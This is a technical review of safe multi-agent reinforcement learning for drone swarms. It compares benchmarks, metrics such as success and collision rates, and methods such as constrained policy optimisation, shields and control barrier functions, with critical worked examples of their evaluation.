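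The same three researchers tested a later method, reMARL, in a different arena in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2025). Teams of two to ten drones cross the arena while one or two obstacles move towards them. The policy again controls only the heading. An episode ends at a collision or when every drone has reached its target. The reward encourages the drones to fly along smooth curves around the obstacles, like contour lines around a hill. In teams of more than three, reMARL earned more reward than COMA, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and independent learners.

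The reMARL results include no success rate or collision rate, and a reward curve cannot show how many episodes ended in a collision. Huang and colleagues do report the smallest distances in a comparison with an older planning method. reMARL's drones came within 24.8 units of an obstacle and 29.5 of each other, both above the collision threshold of 20. With the older method, the smallest distances were 38.7 to an obstacle and 40.3 between drones. reMARL flew more smoothly and reacted much faster, but its smallest distance to an obstacle was about a third shorter.

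Su and Aouf (2026) report both success and collision rates in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The July 2026 study uses two drones in AirSim mazes. Each drone measures distances with a laser sensor and chooses a velocity in three dimensions without communicating with the other. An episode succeeds if both drones reach their goals before the time limit, and the collision rate is the share of episodes with any collision.

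In one maze, Su and Aouf found a success rate of 80 per cent and a collision rate of 40 per cent over 20 episodes. That is 16 successes and 8 episodes with a collision, so at least four episodes had both. A collision therefore doesn't always end an episode or rule out success. Under their training schedule, the maze still counts as mastered, because the limit on the collision rate there is 40 per cent. The success rate alone would make the team look much safer than it was.

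In a maze not used in training, Su and Aouf's method succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes, against 30 per cent for MAPPO and 45 per cent for a simpler version of their own method. It had a collision rate of 10 per cent, against 35 per cent for MAPPO and 40 per cent for the simpler version. These differences are large, but each rate is based on 20 episodes, so a single episode changes it by five percentage points. MAPPO's observations also left out the description of the local maze structure that the new method uses. Su and Aouf count this description as part of their contribution, so the result supports their whole system but doesn't show that its learning algorithm is better than MAPPO.

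A low collision rate also means little unless the drones complete the task. When Su and Aouf removed the part of the network that switches between ways of flying, success in the unseen maze fell to 25 per cent, but collisions also fell, from 10 to 5 per cent. One drone usually ended the episode far from its goal, and a team that gets stuck has fewer chances to crash in the rest of the maze.

### Success weighted by path length

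Unlike a plain success rate, success weighted by path length gives less credit for detours. A drone scores 0 if it fails and l / max(p, l) if it succeeds, where l is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the path it flew. The final score is the average over all drones and episodes.

Suppose the shortest path for each of four drones is 10 metres. One flies 10 metres and scores 1, another flies 12.5 metres and scores 0.8, and a third flies 20 metres and scores 0.5. The fourth collides and scores 0. The success rate is 75 per cent, but the path-weighted score is 2.3 / 4, or 0.575.

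Huang and colleagues used both scores for their camera-equipped drones in AirSim. They score each drone separately and count it as successful only if it reaches its goal in time without any collision, a stricter rule than Su and Aouf's. In the most crowded of their random scenes, 89.5 per cent of drones succeeded with their method and 81.8 per cent with a rival method that processed the camera images differently. The rival method had the higher path-weighted score, 0.745 to 0.715, because its drones took shorter paths.

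For a team that must above all avoid crashes, the plain success rate gives the better ranking here, because the path-weighted score lets efficiency make up for failure. If all four drones in the example fly 20 metres and arrive safely, they score 0.5. If three fly straight to their goals and the fourth crashes, they score 0.75. The path-weighted score is useful for comparing the routes of methods that are about equally safe, but it is a poor choice as the only score.

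### When a simulator becomes a benchmark

Supporters of StarCraft battles can object that a simulator is not yet a benchmark. A simulator calculates what happens when the drones act, but it may lack the fixed tasks, agreed score and published results for standard methods that SMAC has.

The objection applies to much of the software described here. Tayal fixes tasks, default rewards and episode lengths, and supplies conventional controllers for comparison, but reference policies trained by reinforcement learning are still only planned. Wide use has made gym-pybullet-drones a common point of comparison, but hovering is a narrow test of teamwork. OmniDrones is better in this respect because it is designed for tasks with several drones. The main comparisons for GzDRL and Crazyflow are between simulators, which helps a researcher choose software but doesn't show which training method produces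 the better team.

Environments built for single papers, such as MACAEnv and the AirSim mazes, have tasks, scores and results for several methods, but the tasks and collision rules differ from paper to paper, so the results are hard to compare. Even the three researchers who built MACAEnv changed the arena and the rule for ending an episode when they tested reMARL.

This is a gap in the benchmarks, not an argument against simulating flight. One of Tayal's demonstrations could fill part of it. Twelve drones start on a circle, and each has to reach the opposite side without hitting the others. To make this a benchmark, someone would have to fix the starting positions and the time limit, decide whether a collision ends the episode, and publish results for the usual methods over enough seeds. The simulation should include downwash, so that a drone disturbs any teammates it flies over.

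## The case for limiting average cost

Supporters of constrained learning would measure the cost of unsafe events separately from the reward and keep its average below a limit, however much reward the team could earn by exceeding it. They object to subtracting penalties for these events from the reward.

The four-drone task shows the difficulty with penalties. At 0.1 points per step, a shortcut that saves 30 steps is worth 3 points. If a near miss costs 2 points, training will favour a shortcut that causes one. A penalty of 5 would rule out this shortcut, but not one that saves 60 steps. The designer has to guess in advance how much the team could gain by being unsafe. Larger penalties can also disrupt training. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) reports that raising its collision penalty further did not make the agents safer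 and stopped the rewards from converging.

### The constrained Markov game

Gu and colleagues state the problem as a constrained Markov game. A Markov game is a model of several agents in a shared environment, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. The constrained version gives each agent i one or more cost functions Cᵢⱼ, each with its own limit dᵢⱼ. The aim is to find the joint policy π that solves

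maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢⱼ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ] ≤ dᵢⱼ for every agent i and every cost j.

Here R is the team's shared reward, s is the state, a is the joint action, aᵢ is agent i's own action and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so a teammate can affect that cost only by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light and disrupts traffic, which endangers others later.

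Each of the four drones could have one limit on near misses and another on time spent outside the arena, for eight limits in all. A team that exceeds any one of them fails, whatever its return. Nobody has to weigh the limits against the reward or against each other.

Discounting applies to the costs too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 1 on the discounted cost allows about 1.6 near misses per 100-step episode if they are spread evenly. A benchmark's documentation should therefore specify whether the limit applies to discounted costs or to a plain count.

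The limit also lets the designer trade safety against performance directly. Du and colleagues trained two agents among two obstacles, once with a limit of 1 and once with a limit of 6. Under the stricter limit, the agents took longer but safer paths, and their reward rose more slowly in training.

### A price on cost

MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost by giving it a weight in a policy's overall score. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, a high enough weight will make its score worse than that of any policy that stays within the limit.

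In each training cycle, the team plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records rewards and costs separately. A central critic estimates the advantage of each joint action, meaning how much more reward it brings than the team's usual behaviour in that state. Cost critics make the same estimate for each agent's costs. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each update accounts for the changes that earlier agents just made. An action's score is its reward advantage minus a penalty weight times its cost advantage, and each agent makes high-scoring actions more likely. Finally, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the penalty weight.

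Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give a simple form of this adjustment:

new price = old price + α × (average cost − limit)

The step size α controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes, and the multiplier stays between zero and a fixed maximum. Suppose the limit on average cost is 1, the multiplier is 0.5 and α is 0.1. A shortcut with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1.5 scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so the agent learns to take it more often. If the average cost is then 3, the multiplier rises to 0.7. The shortcut now scores −0.05, and the agent learns to avoid it. If the average cost then drops to 0.5, the multiplier falls to 0.65 and the shortcut scores 0.025, so the agent starts to favor it slightly again. The average cost can swing above and below the limit in this way before it settles.

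In Gu and colleagues' version, the penalty weight resets to zero before each agent's update and then changes over five rounds. They acknowledge that five rounds may be too few early in training.

*Two-Timescale Trajectory Control, Task Reassignment and Resource Scheduling* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies MAPPO-Lagrangian to five drones that carry out computing tasks for 20 devices on the ground. The drones fly over a 500-by-500-metre area, and each chooses its velocity in three dimensions. They must limit delay and energy use while staying at least 3 metres apart, inside the flight area and below 50 metres per second. Each drone has a single cost that adds up all three kinds of breach, so the limit on that cost does not separate near collisions from speeding.

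Here the Lagrange multiplier carries over from one update to the next and changes by 0.05 × 0.99 × (average cost − limit). If the average cost exceeds the limit by 2, the multiplier rises by about 0.1. But Li and colleagues set the limit at zero, and their cost is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. They also subtract the cost from the reward. Training therefore penalizes each breach twice, once at a fixed rate and once at the multiplier's changing rate, which blurs the separation between reward and cost that the method is supposed to provide.

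When Li and colleagues replaced the constrained method with ordinary MAPPO, energy use rose by 18 per cent and delay hardly changed. They write that the replacement also made it hard to satisfy strict limits such as the safe distance, but they report no violation rate for either version. Their headline 28 per cent reduction in "total system cost" covers delay and energy, not safety.

### A limit on each update

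MACPO follows the same cycle until an agent is about to change its policy. It then looks for the best change that should keep the cost within the limit, by solving

maximise g·x subject to (J − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The unknown x is the change in the network's weights. The vectors g and b describe how reward and cost respond to small changes in the weights. J is the current average cost, and d is its limit. H measures how much a change in the weights alters the agent's choice of actions, and δ caps that effect. Researchers call the changes within this cap the trust region, because the estimates are reliable only close to the current policy.

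If the average cost is 0.9 and the limit is 1, the agent may choose only among changes predicted to add at most 0.1 to the cost. Because the predictions are approximate, MACPO tests the chosen step on the recorded episodes and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost is within the limit. If the policy still ends up unsafe, MACPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost regardless of the reward.

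This design comes from a bound that Gu and colleagues prove. After an update, an agent's average cost is at most its old cost, plus the predicted change, plus a penalty for how far all the agents' policies have moved. The penalty is that movement times 4γA / (1 − γ)², where A is the largest cost advantage in absolute value. With γ at 0.99 and A at 1, the factor is 39,600, so a team with one unit of cost to spare could move its policies by only about 0.000025 in total. In the MuJoCo experiments, they allow each agent an average movement of 0.0065, more than 250 times as much, so the practical version is a very loose approximation of the proven one.

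Zhao and colleagues criticise MACPO for its heavy computation. They also report that its updates often become infeasible and that the recovery steps waste experience. Their method, MAFOCOPS, avoids the demanding matrix calculation, and they report better results than MACPO on two of the benchmarks built to test it.

### Benchmarks with jointed robots

Gu and colleagues created Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite to test their methods. The journal version of their work, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, adds Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym. All three simulate jointed robots, not drones. In most tasks, an agent controls only some of a robot's joints. In 2x4-Ant, for example, two agents each control four joints of the same four-legged robot.

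| Benchmark | Task | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Ant, ManyAgent Ant | coming within 1.8 metres of a wall, or toppling over |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | HalfCheetah | coming within 9 metres of a moving bomb |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Lift, Stack | a gripper coming within 2 centimetres of the table |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | TwoArmPegInHole | the peg entering a forbidden area |
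| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym | ShadowHandOver | one finger moving outside its permitted range |

In the MuJoCo and Robosuite tasks, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so a robot that stays too close to a wall for 20 steps accumulates a cost of 20. Gu and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah. Without discounting, a limit of 0.2 allows an average of one unsafe step in every five episodes of 1,000 steps.

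These tasks test whether several controllers can keep a shared machine safe. They can't show whether separate machines avoid each other, because two groups of joints in one body cannot have a near miss the way two drones can.

In the original 2021 experiments, with five seeds per method, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to zero or nearly zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. MACPO's cost fell more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward, and on the Ant tasks it earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. But neither method earned more than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates its agents one after another. HAPPO, MAPPO and independent PPO far exceeded the cost limits.

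That last result is unsurprising, because the reward in these tasks doesn't account for walls or bombs. The experiments show that agents can learn from a separate cost, but comparing this approach with a well-chosen penalty in the reward would better test whether separating the cost helps.

Safety-Gymnasium (Ji et al., 2023) includes multi-agent tasks that come somewhat closer to the drone problem. Some again divide one robot's joints among the agents and assign a cost of 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. In others, two separate robots head for their own goals, and the cost covers collisions between them and, at harder levels, entry into hazard areas. These tasks don't involve flight either.

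### A limit on collisions

Du and colleagues provide the missing comparison with penalties. Their method, SS-MARL, builds on MACPO by adding a network that passes messages between nearby agents and works with any number of agents. It also extends the recovery step to several limits at once. Limits that the policy stays within get no weight, and the others get more weight the further the policy exceeds them. For example, if the average cost is 2 above one limit and 1 above another, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

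The agents move in two dimensions, with momentum, and there are as many obstacles as agents. Each agent has to reach its own goal while avoiding the obstacles and the other agents. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 1 per agent in an episode of 100 steps. SS-MARL and MACPO train with this limit, while InforMARL and MAPPO subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision.

The table gives the average cost per agent over 100 test episodes, followed by the share of episodes in which every agent reached its goal. The costs are the published figures, which appear to be team totals, divided by the number of agents.

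| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 0.69; 100% | 0.69; 93% | 0.78; 3% |
| InforMARL | 1.31; 98% | 1.94; 52% | 1.56; 0% |
| MACPO, shared policy | 2.57; 87% | 3.92; 0% | 4.24; 0% |
| MAPPO | 3.47; 96% | 2.31; 6% | 4.23; 0% |

SS-MARL stays within the cost limit for every team size, but MACPO never does. Much of this difference probably comes from the network, because MACPO has no message passing here. InforMARL is a fairer comparison for judging the effect of the cost limit, since it also passes messages and has the same sensing range. With three agents, it has nearly twice as many collisions as SS-MARL and almost the same success rate, which is reasonable evidence for using a separate cost.

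With nine agents, SS-MARL still meets its limit but succeeds in only 3 per cent of episodes. The cause may be the training or the 100-step time limit. Du and colleagues also trained SS-MARL with three agents and tested it with larger teams of up to 96 in 200-step episodes, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. For the largest team, they report only that there were fewer than five collisions per agent, so the original limit may not have held. They also ran the method on three and then six small wheeled vehicles, which did not collide.

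### Limits in plain language

A cost function has to express a safety rule in numbers, which is difficult for a rule such as "keep left unless overtaking". *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LaMaSafe, a benchmark with rules written in ordinary sentences, and SMALL, a method for learning to follow them.

SMALL uses a language model to shorten the rule and a second model to turn both the rule and a description of the agent's situation into lists of numbers. A third model predicts whether the agent is breaking the rule. If it predicts no violation, the cost is zero; otherwise, the cost depends on how closely the situation matches the rule. SMALL penalizes this predicted cost when training the agents and uses the true number of violations only to evaluate them.

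LaMaSafe has three environments. In Grid, agents look for coloured balls and incur a cost of 1 for colliding or for entering a forbidden area, such as lava or water. In Goal, simulated robots move between targets and incur a cost for touching hazards or vases, depending on the rule, and for coming within a metre of each other. In Highway, five trained cars share a road with five others under four rules from the UK Highway Code. Breaking a rule incurs a cost of 1, and a crash incurs a cost of 5.

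Wang and colleagues ran each method with three seeds. In the easy Goal task with two four-legged robots, HAPPO earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 22.4. Adding SMALL reduced the cost by 74 per cent, to 5.8, and the reward by about 7 per cent, to 11.6. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent the rule with random ones, the cost rose to 34.5, which suggests that the agents had been using the rule's meaning. When they removed the yes-or-no judgement, the cost fell slightly, to 4.8, but the reward fell to 5.1 because the agents became too cautious.

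HAPPO also received the rule in numerical form but incurred no cost for breaking it, so this is another comparison with a method that had little incentive to be safe. Wang and colleagues define a cost limit but compare costs only between methods, without reporting whether any method met a particular limit. They also say that SMALL offers no formal guarantee. A drone operator using SMALL could change a rule without writing a new cost function, but would depend on a language model to recognise every breach.

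### Two teams with the same average

All these methods control an average, and very different distributions of violations can have the same average. Suppose two drone teams fly 100 episodes each. Team A breaks a safety rule once in every episode, while Team B breaks it 100 times in one episode and never in the other 99. Both have an average cost of 1 per episode, so both meet a limit of 1.

Which team is safer depends on how violations cause harm. If any violation can destroy a drone, Team B is much safer, because 99 of its flights have none. If a brief breach is harmless but a long one is dangerous, as when a drone enters restricted airspace, Team A is safer. Discounting doesn't resolve this, because it makes the ranking depend on when the violations happen. If Team B's violations fill all 100 steps of its bad episode, its average discounted cost is about 0.63. Team A's is 1 if its violations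 come at the start and about 0.55 if they come at step 60.

Supporters of average limits can reply that the problem is the choice of cost. A designer who wants to prevent any violation can assign a cost of 1 to each episode that contains at least one. Team A's average is then 1 and Team B's is 0.01, so only Team B meets a limit of 0.05. A designer who fears long breaches can square the number of violations in each episode. Team A's average is still 1, but Team B's rises to 100. Serious events can also have a higher cost than minor ones, as in LaMaSafe's Highway, although a limit there still counts one crash the same as five broken rules.

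Another option is to limit the tail risk, for example the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. That average is 1 for Team A and 20 for Team B, so Team B would fail a tail limit of 2 even with the original cost. Gu and colleagues cite work by Chow and others from 2017 on learning under such limits.

These replies show that a constrained method can treat the two teams differently, but only if the designer knows which pattern of violations matters and runs enough test episodes. Gu and colleagues' settings specify 32 evaluation episodes, and 5 per cent of 32 is fewer than two. If each Team B episode has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, there is a 72 per cent chance that none of the 32 will be. Team B's measured cost would then be zero, which meets even the limit that zero-violation methods aim for.

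## The case for counting every violation

A mid-air collision can destroy two drones, and a good average over the other flights does not undo it. Researchers who start from this point define safety as a condition that must hold at every step for every agent. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, write it as

hᵢ(oᵢᵏ) ≤ 0 for every agent i and every step k ≥ 0.

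Here oᵢᵏ is what agent i observes at step k, and hᵢ is a number that is positive whenever the agent is unsafe. For the half-metre rule in the four-drone task, hᵢ could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest teammate, which gives −0.2 at 0.7 metres and 0.1 at 0.4 metres.

Zero violations is a reasonable standard for collisions, but Zhang and colleagues go too far in claiming that real robots always require it, since some brief breaches are harmless.

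Setting the cost limit to zero in a constrained method appears to impose the same standard, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations practically never happen. But training is difficult with a limit of zero because the Lagrange multiplier can only rise, as in Li and colleagues' drone task. Zhang and colleagues argue that a growing multiplier makes the updates increasingly large until training becomes unstable. Supporters of the strict standard have therefore turned to other tools.

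### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that checks actions against a model of the task. Some shields replace unsafe actions, and others hide them before the agent chooses, which researchers call masking.

A shield has to account for more than the next step, because a drone can be clear of a wall and still be moving too fast to stop. Designers therefore take every state in a simplified, finite model of the task and remove the unsafe ones. They then keep removing states from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until no more states meet that condition. The team can stay safe forever from any remaining state, and the shield permits only the actions that keep the team within those states.

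Shielding, which blocks unsafe actions, is harder with a team of drones. Suppose two drones face each other across a gap wide enough for only one. Each can wait or go, and the only unsafe combination is both going. A central shield could permit the other three combinations, but it would need a radio link at every step. If each drone instead has its own shield that permits only actions that are safe whatever the other drone does, both must wait and neither gets through.

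*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves an abstract version of this problem with contracts. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent. If drone 2 promises to wait, drone 1's shield can let drone 1 go. Before training, the algorithm checks that the promises in a contract together imply the safety rule and that the agents can keep them from the starting state onwards. During training, it tries the contracts that passed and comes to favour those with a higher team reward.

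Adalat and colleagues tested this on six tasks, none with drones. The tasks involve trains on a single track, warehouse robots, a platoon of cars, routing on a grid, collecting food, and a passage with doors that stay open only while teammates stand on pressure plates. Each task has two or three learning agents. They compared 15 variants of the learning algorithms, using three seeds of a million steps each.

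In the warehouse and routing tasks, ordinary separate shields were impossible to build for the chosen rules. In the passage task, the ordinary shield blocked both doors to the agent that had to reach the goal, so the team obeyed the rule but could not finish. Where ordinary shields did work, teams using the contracts earned more reward, nearly as much as a team with a central controller and a central shield.

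Adalat and colleagues do not define a safe rate. An episode is safe only if its whole sequence of states satisfies the rule, and they argue for safety mainly by proving that certified shields prevent violations. Some of the rules have little to do with physical danger; in the food task, a violation is a failed attempt to pick something up. The search for contracts is also laborious. For the car platoon, the algorithm examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. Drones that move continuously in three dimensions would need a much larger finite model, and the proof holds only if that model includes everything relevant to the rule.

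### Barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the safety margin as a number and limits how fast that number may shrink. Suppose two drones are 3 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart, so their margin is 2 metres. A rule might require them to keep at least 80 per cent of the margin at each step. After one step the margin must be at least 1.6 metres, so the drones must be at least 2.6 metres apart. The minimum separation falls to 2.28 metres after two steps and about 1.21 metres after ten. The drones may keep approaching each other, more and more slowly, but their separation never reaches 1 metre.

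Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, use a function B that is zero or negative in safe states and require

B(next state) ≤ B(current state) − α(B(current state)),

where α sets how much of the margin the agents may use up in one step. In the example, B is 1 minus the distance and α(B) is 0.2B, so B may rise from −2 to −1.6 at most.

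A valid barrier function for drones with momentum must account for speed and thrust as well as distance, because it has to leave at least one possible action in every state it marks as safe. Distance alone does not guarantee this. If the two drones approach each other at 6 metres per second and act every tenth of a second, the gap between them will shrink by about 0.6 metres in the next step, and braking may not reduce that to the permitted 0.4. Engineers can derive valid functions by hand for simple models of motion, but this is difficult for complicated ones.

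The usual way to apply a barrier function is with a safety filter, which replaces the policy's action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. Zhang and colleagues object that the filter needs a known model of motion. It also minimizes only the change at the current step, which can leave agents in deadlock.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DGPPO, uses no filter and trains the policy itself to satisfy the inequality. To get a barrier function without a model of motion, it trains a network to predict the largest value that h will take from now on under the current policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact maximum is a valid barrier function. The main idea is that this maximum can't rise as the policy runs, because it is taken over fewer remaining moments.

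DGPPO also prevents safe states from cancelling out violations in an average. Suppose a policy satisfies the inequality with 0.1 to spare in nine states out of ten and violates it by 0.5 in the tenth. The average is −0.04, which looks safe. DGPPO counts the nine surpluses as zero, so the average becomes 0.05 and training still corrects the violation. Across tasks from three simulation engines, Zhang and colleagues report safety rates near 100 per cent with the same training settings throughout. They count an agent as unsafe if it enters an unsafe state at any time in the trajectory.

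*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same group, starts from a known model of motion and a controller that reaches the goals but may not account for safety. It links each agent to the neighbours within its sensing range and learns one barrier function that works for any number of neighbours. To be safe, every agent must stay more than two body radii from every other agent, and more than one from every obstacle, at all times. The agents must also reach their goals, so hovering in place doesn't solve the problem.

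Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight agents and tested it with more than 1,000. In complex environments with realistic dynamics such as the Crazyflie's, it outperformed the best hand-designed barrier method by up to 20 per cent in teams of up to 256, and leading reinforcement-learning methods by up to 40 per cent with 1,024 agents. They also ran it on real Crazyflies, including eight that swapped places. But they reported a success rate of only "over 55%" in such environments, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The safety proof applies to a function that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, and a trained network only approximates such a function.

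### One quantity for task and safety

Def-MARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues built around their every-step definition, combines the task and the safety condition by means of the epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation. It solves

minimise z subject to min over π of max{ h(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0.

J(π) is the task cost under policy π, which measures how badly the team does its job. Unlike the cost in constrained learning, it has nothing to do with safety. h(π) is the worst value of h for any agent at any step. The new variable z is a limit on the task cost. For a given z, training reduces whichever is larger, the worst violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. The best z is the smallest one at which some policy stays within the limit and has no violations.

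Suppose policy A has a task cost of 30, but two of its drones come within 0.4 metres of each other, so h is 0.1. Policy B has a task cost of 40, and its drones never come closer than 0.7 metres, so h is −0.2. With a budget z of 35, A scores max(0.1, −5) = 0.1 and B scores max(−0.2, 5) = 5, so both fail. With a budget of 40, B scores 0 and passes. A still scores 0.1, and no larger budget or lower task cost can reduce that. Training is also steadier than with a multiplier, because z is subtracted from the task cost and does not magnify the updates.

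The policy network takes the budget z as an input and is trained with many values of z. In flight, each agent looks for the smallest budget at which its own network predicts no violation. In theory, connected agents should then share these budgets and all use the largest, but Zhang and colleagues found that skipping this step made little difference.

### Def-MARL in simulation and in flight

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with InforMARL, using three sizes of safety penalty, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, using three settings of its multiplier. They trained each method with three seeds and tested it from 32 starting positions. The comparison covered eight simulated tasks. In six, three agents with momentum move in a plane among three obstacles, for example to cover a set of goals or form a line. The other two use a jointed running robot that must not hit a moving wall.

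The safety rate in these simulations is the share of agents that stay safe over the whole trajectory. In the six planar tasks, Def-MARL's rate was between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent. Baselines with small penalties had frequent violations, while those with large penalties were about as safe as Def-MARL but much worse at the task. In a corridor task, the agents with the largest penalties gave up on the goals.

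The comparison is less fair to MAPPO-Lagrangian than it looks. In two of the three settings, the multiplier hardly changed from its starting value because the official code uses a tiny step size, so the method behaved much like one with a fixed penalty. In the third, the multiplier did change and training was unstable, as the theory predicts.

Def-MARL's results also fall slightly short of the strict standard. With three agents, 97.9 per cent of agents stayed safe, so between 2.1 and 6.3 per cent of episodes contained an unsafe agent, depending on how often several were unsafe at once. The gap between the per-agent and per-episode rates grows with the size of the team. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and tested it with 512, 99.5 per cent of the agents stayed safe, which leaves an average of two or three unsafe agents per episode.

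These violations come from errors in the network's predictions, and a safety buffer can reduce them. On the line task, the safety rate was 93.4 per cent when the budget was chosen without a buffer, 98.6 per cent with the usual buffer and 100 per cent with the largest. The task cost rose from 0.102 with no buffer to 0.127 with the largest.

In real flights, Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan a short way ahead and replans at every step. In one task, three Crazyflies had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, from 16 random starts. A flight succeeded if the drones covered every goal and all stayed safe throughout. Def-MARL succeeded every time. A central planner never succeeded when it had to assign the goals itself, because it sent only the drone nearest the goals. When it was told which drone should take which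 goal, it succeeded in 87.5 per cent of flights. Separate planners on each drone, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5 per cent. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine flights with seven drones.

In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without entering a zone around it. The safety rate here is the share of flights in which both drones stayed safe, which is stricter than the simulations' measure, the share of agents that stayed safe. Def-MARL and the central planner scored 100 per cent, while the separate planners scored 43.75 per cent, or seven flights out of 16. If only one drone was unsafe in each of the other nine flights, the simulations' measure would have given the separate planners about 72 per cent. No drones collided in the unsafe flights, because the safety radius was larger than the drones.

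### When pairwise limits conflict

Most barrier methods treat each pair of agents separately, which can fail even when every pair is safe on its own. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) simulated air taxis that turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. For each pair, they calculated how close the two would come if both did their best to stay apart. Two taxis that started near the edge of the safe region avoided each other. When a third joined them, the taxis broke the safety distance. They were in what control researchers call a leaky corner, where each pair still had a way to stay apart, but one taxi's turn away from its first neighbour took it towards the second.

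Nobody has an efficient way to find every leaky corner in a large team, so Choi and colleagues' method, Layered Safe MARL, trains the policy to avoid crowds. It penalises an agent for approaching others when more than one is already within a "conflict range", which for the Crazyflies is 1 metre, twice the safety distance. A prioritisation rule then picks the most urgent neighbour, and a barrier filter corrects the agent's action with respect to that neighbour. The filter is off for the first half of training so the agents can explore.

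Choi and colleagues trained their method and DGPPO with four simulated Crazyflies and tested them in two settings, alongside a filter with a hand-designed barrier function. Each result covers 25 episodes. They define the near-collision rate as the percentage of near-collision events in the timestamped flight data, so it measures how much of the flying was unsafe rather than how many flights had a near-collision.

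| Method | 4 drones: reached goal | 4 drones: near collisions | 8 drones: reached goal | 8 drones: near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | 96% | 0.04% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Hand-designed barrier | 100% | 0% | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered Safe MARL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The results with eight drones show how badly a safe method can fail in a larger and more crowded team. They are less convincing as a ranking of the methods, because Layered Safe MARL has an exact model of the simulated motion, while DGPPO has to learn from experience.

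Even with that model, the air taxis had near collisions, meaning that they came within about 450 metres of each other. This is far from a crash, but it is still a violation. When eight routes merged into one, the near-collision rate was 0.021 per cent for the full method and 0.055 per cent for a policy trained without regard to safety. If the rate counts each taxi at each second, 0.021 per cent over a mean journey of 450 seconds is roughly three-quarters of a second per episode for the eight taxis together. Where two corridors crossed, the full method was hardly safer than that policy (0.056 against 0.058 per cent), although the full method's journeys were a third shorter. Choi and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

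### What a guarantee depends on

A proof of zero violations holds only for the model it assumes. Choi and colleagues' filter models the Crazyflie as a point that accelerates in a horizontal plane, so it cannot account for downwash. Def-MARL's analysis leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. Tracking errors as large as those of Haridevan and colleagues' drone would also cause a filter that assumes exact flight to fail. A designer can add a buffer for such errors only if their size has a known bound. Gusts have no such bound, so for real flight the strict standard is better understood as a target than as something anyone can prove.

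The team must also start from a state in which safety is still possible. Two drones that start 0.6 metres apart and are flying fast towards each other obey the half-metre rule at that moment, but no filter can keep them from breaking it. A filter also needs at least one permitted action at every step. In some states it has none, so some violation is unavoidable, and the designer must decide in advance what the drone does.

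A filter that always has a safe action available may still stop the team from finishing. Choi and colleagues flew three real Crazyflies through two shared waypoints with the filter on. A policy trained without the filter took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing it, and that drone had to come round again. The policy trained with the full method took 12.95 seconds. In a tighter space, the blocked drone might never reach its waypoint. A benchmark that counts every violation therefore has to report task success as well.

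### Credit for the filter or for the policy

Zero violations with a filter on may reflect only the filter. Choi and colleagues trained policies for the simulated Crazyflies in nine ways, including one with no regard to safety. With the filter on, none of the nine caused a violation except in episodes that started in an unsafe state, so the violation count did not distinguish the policy trained without regard to safety from the others. Other measures did. With six drones and three waypoints each, that policy had several agents within the conflict range in 21.9 per cent of the flight data and reached 2.11 waypoints on average, compared with 15.1 per cent and 2.42 waypoints for the full method.

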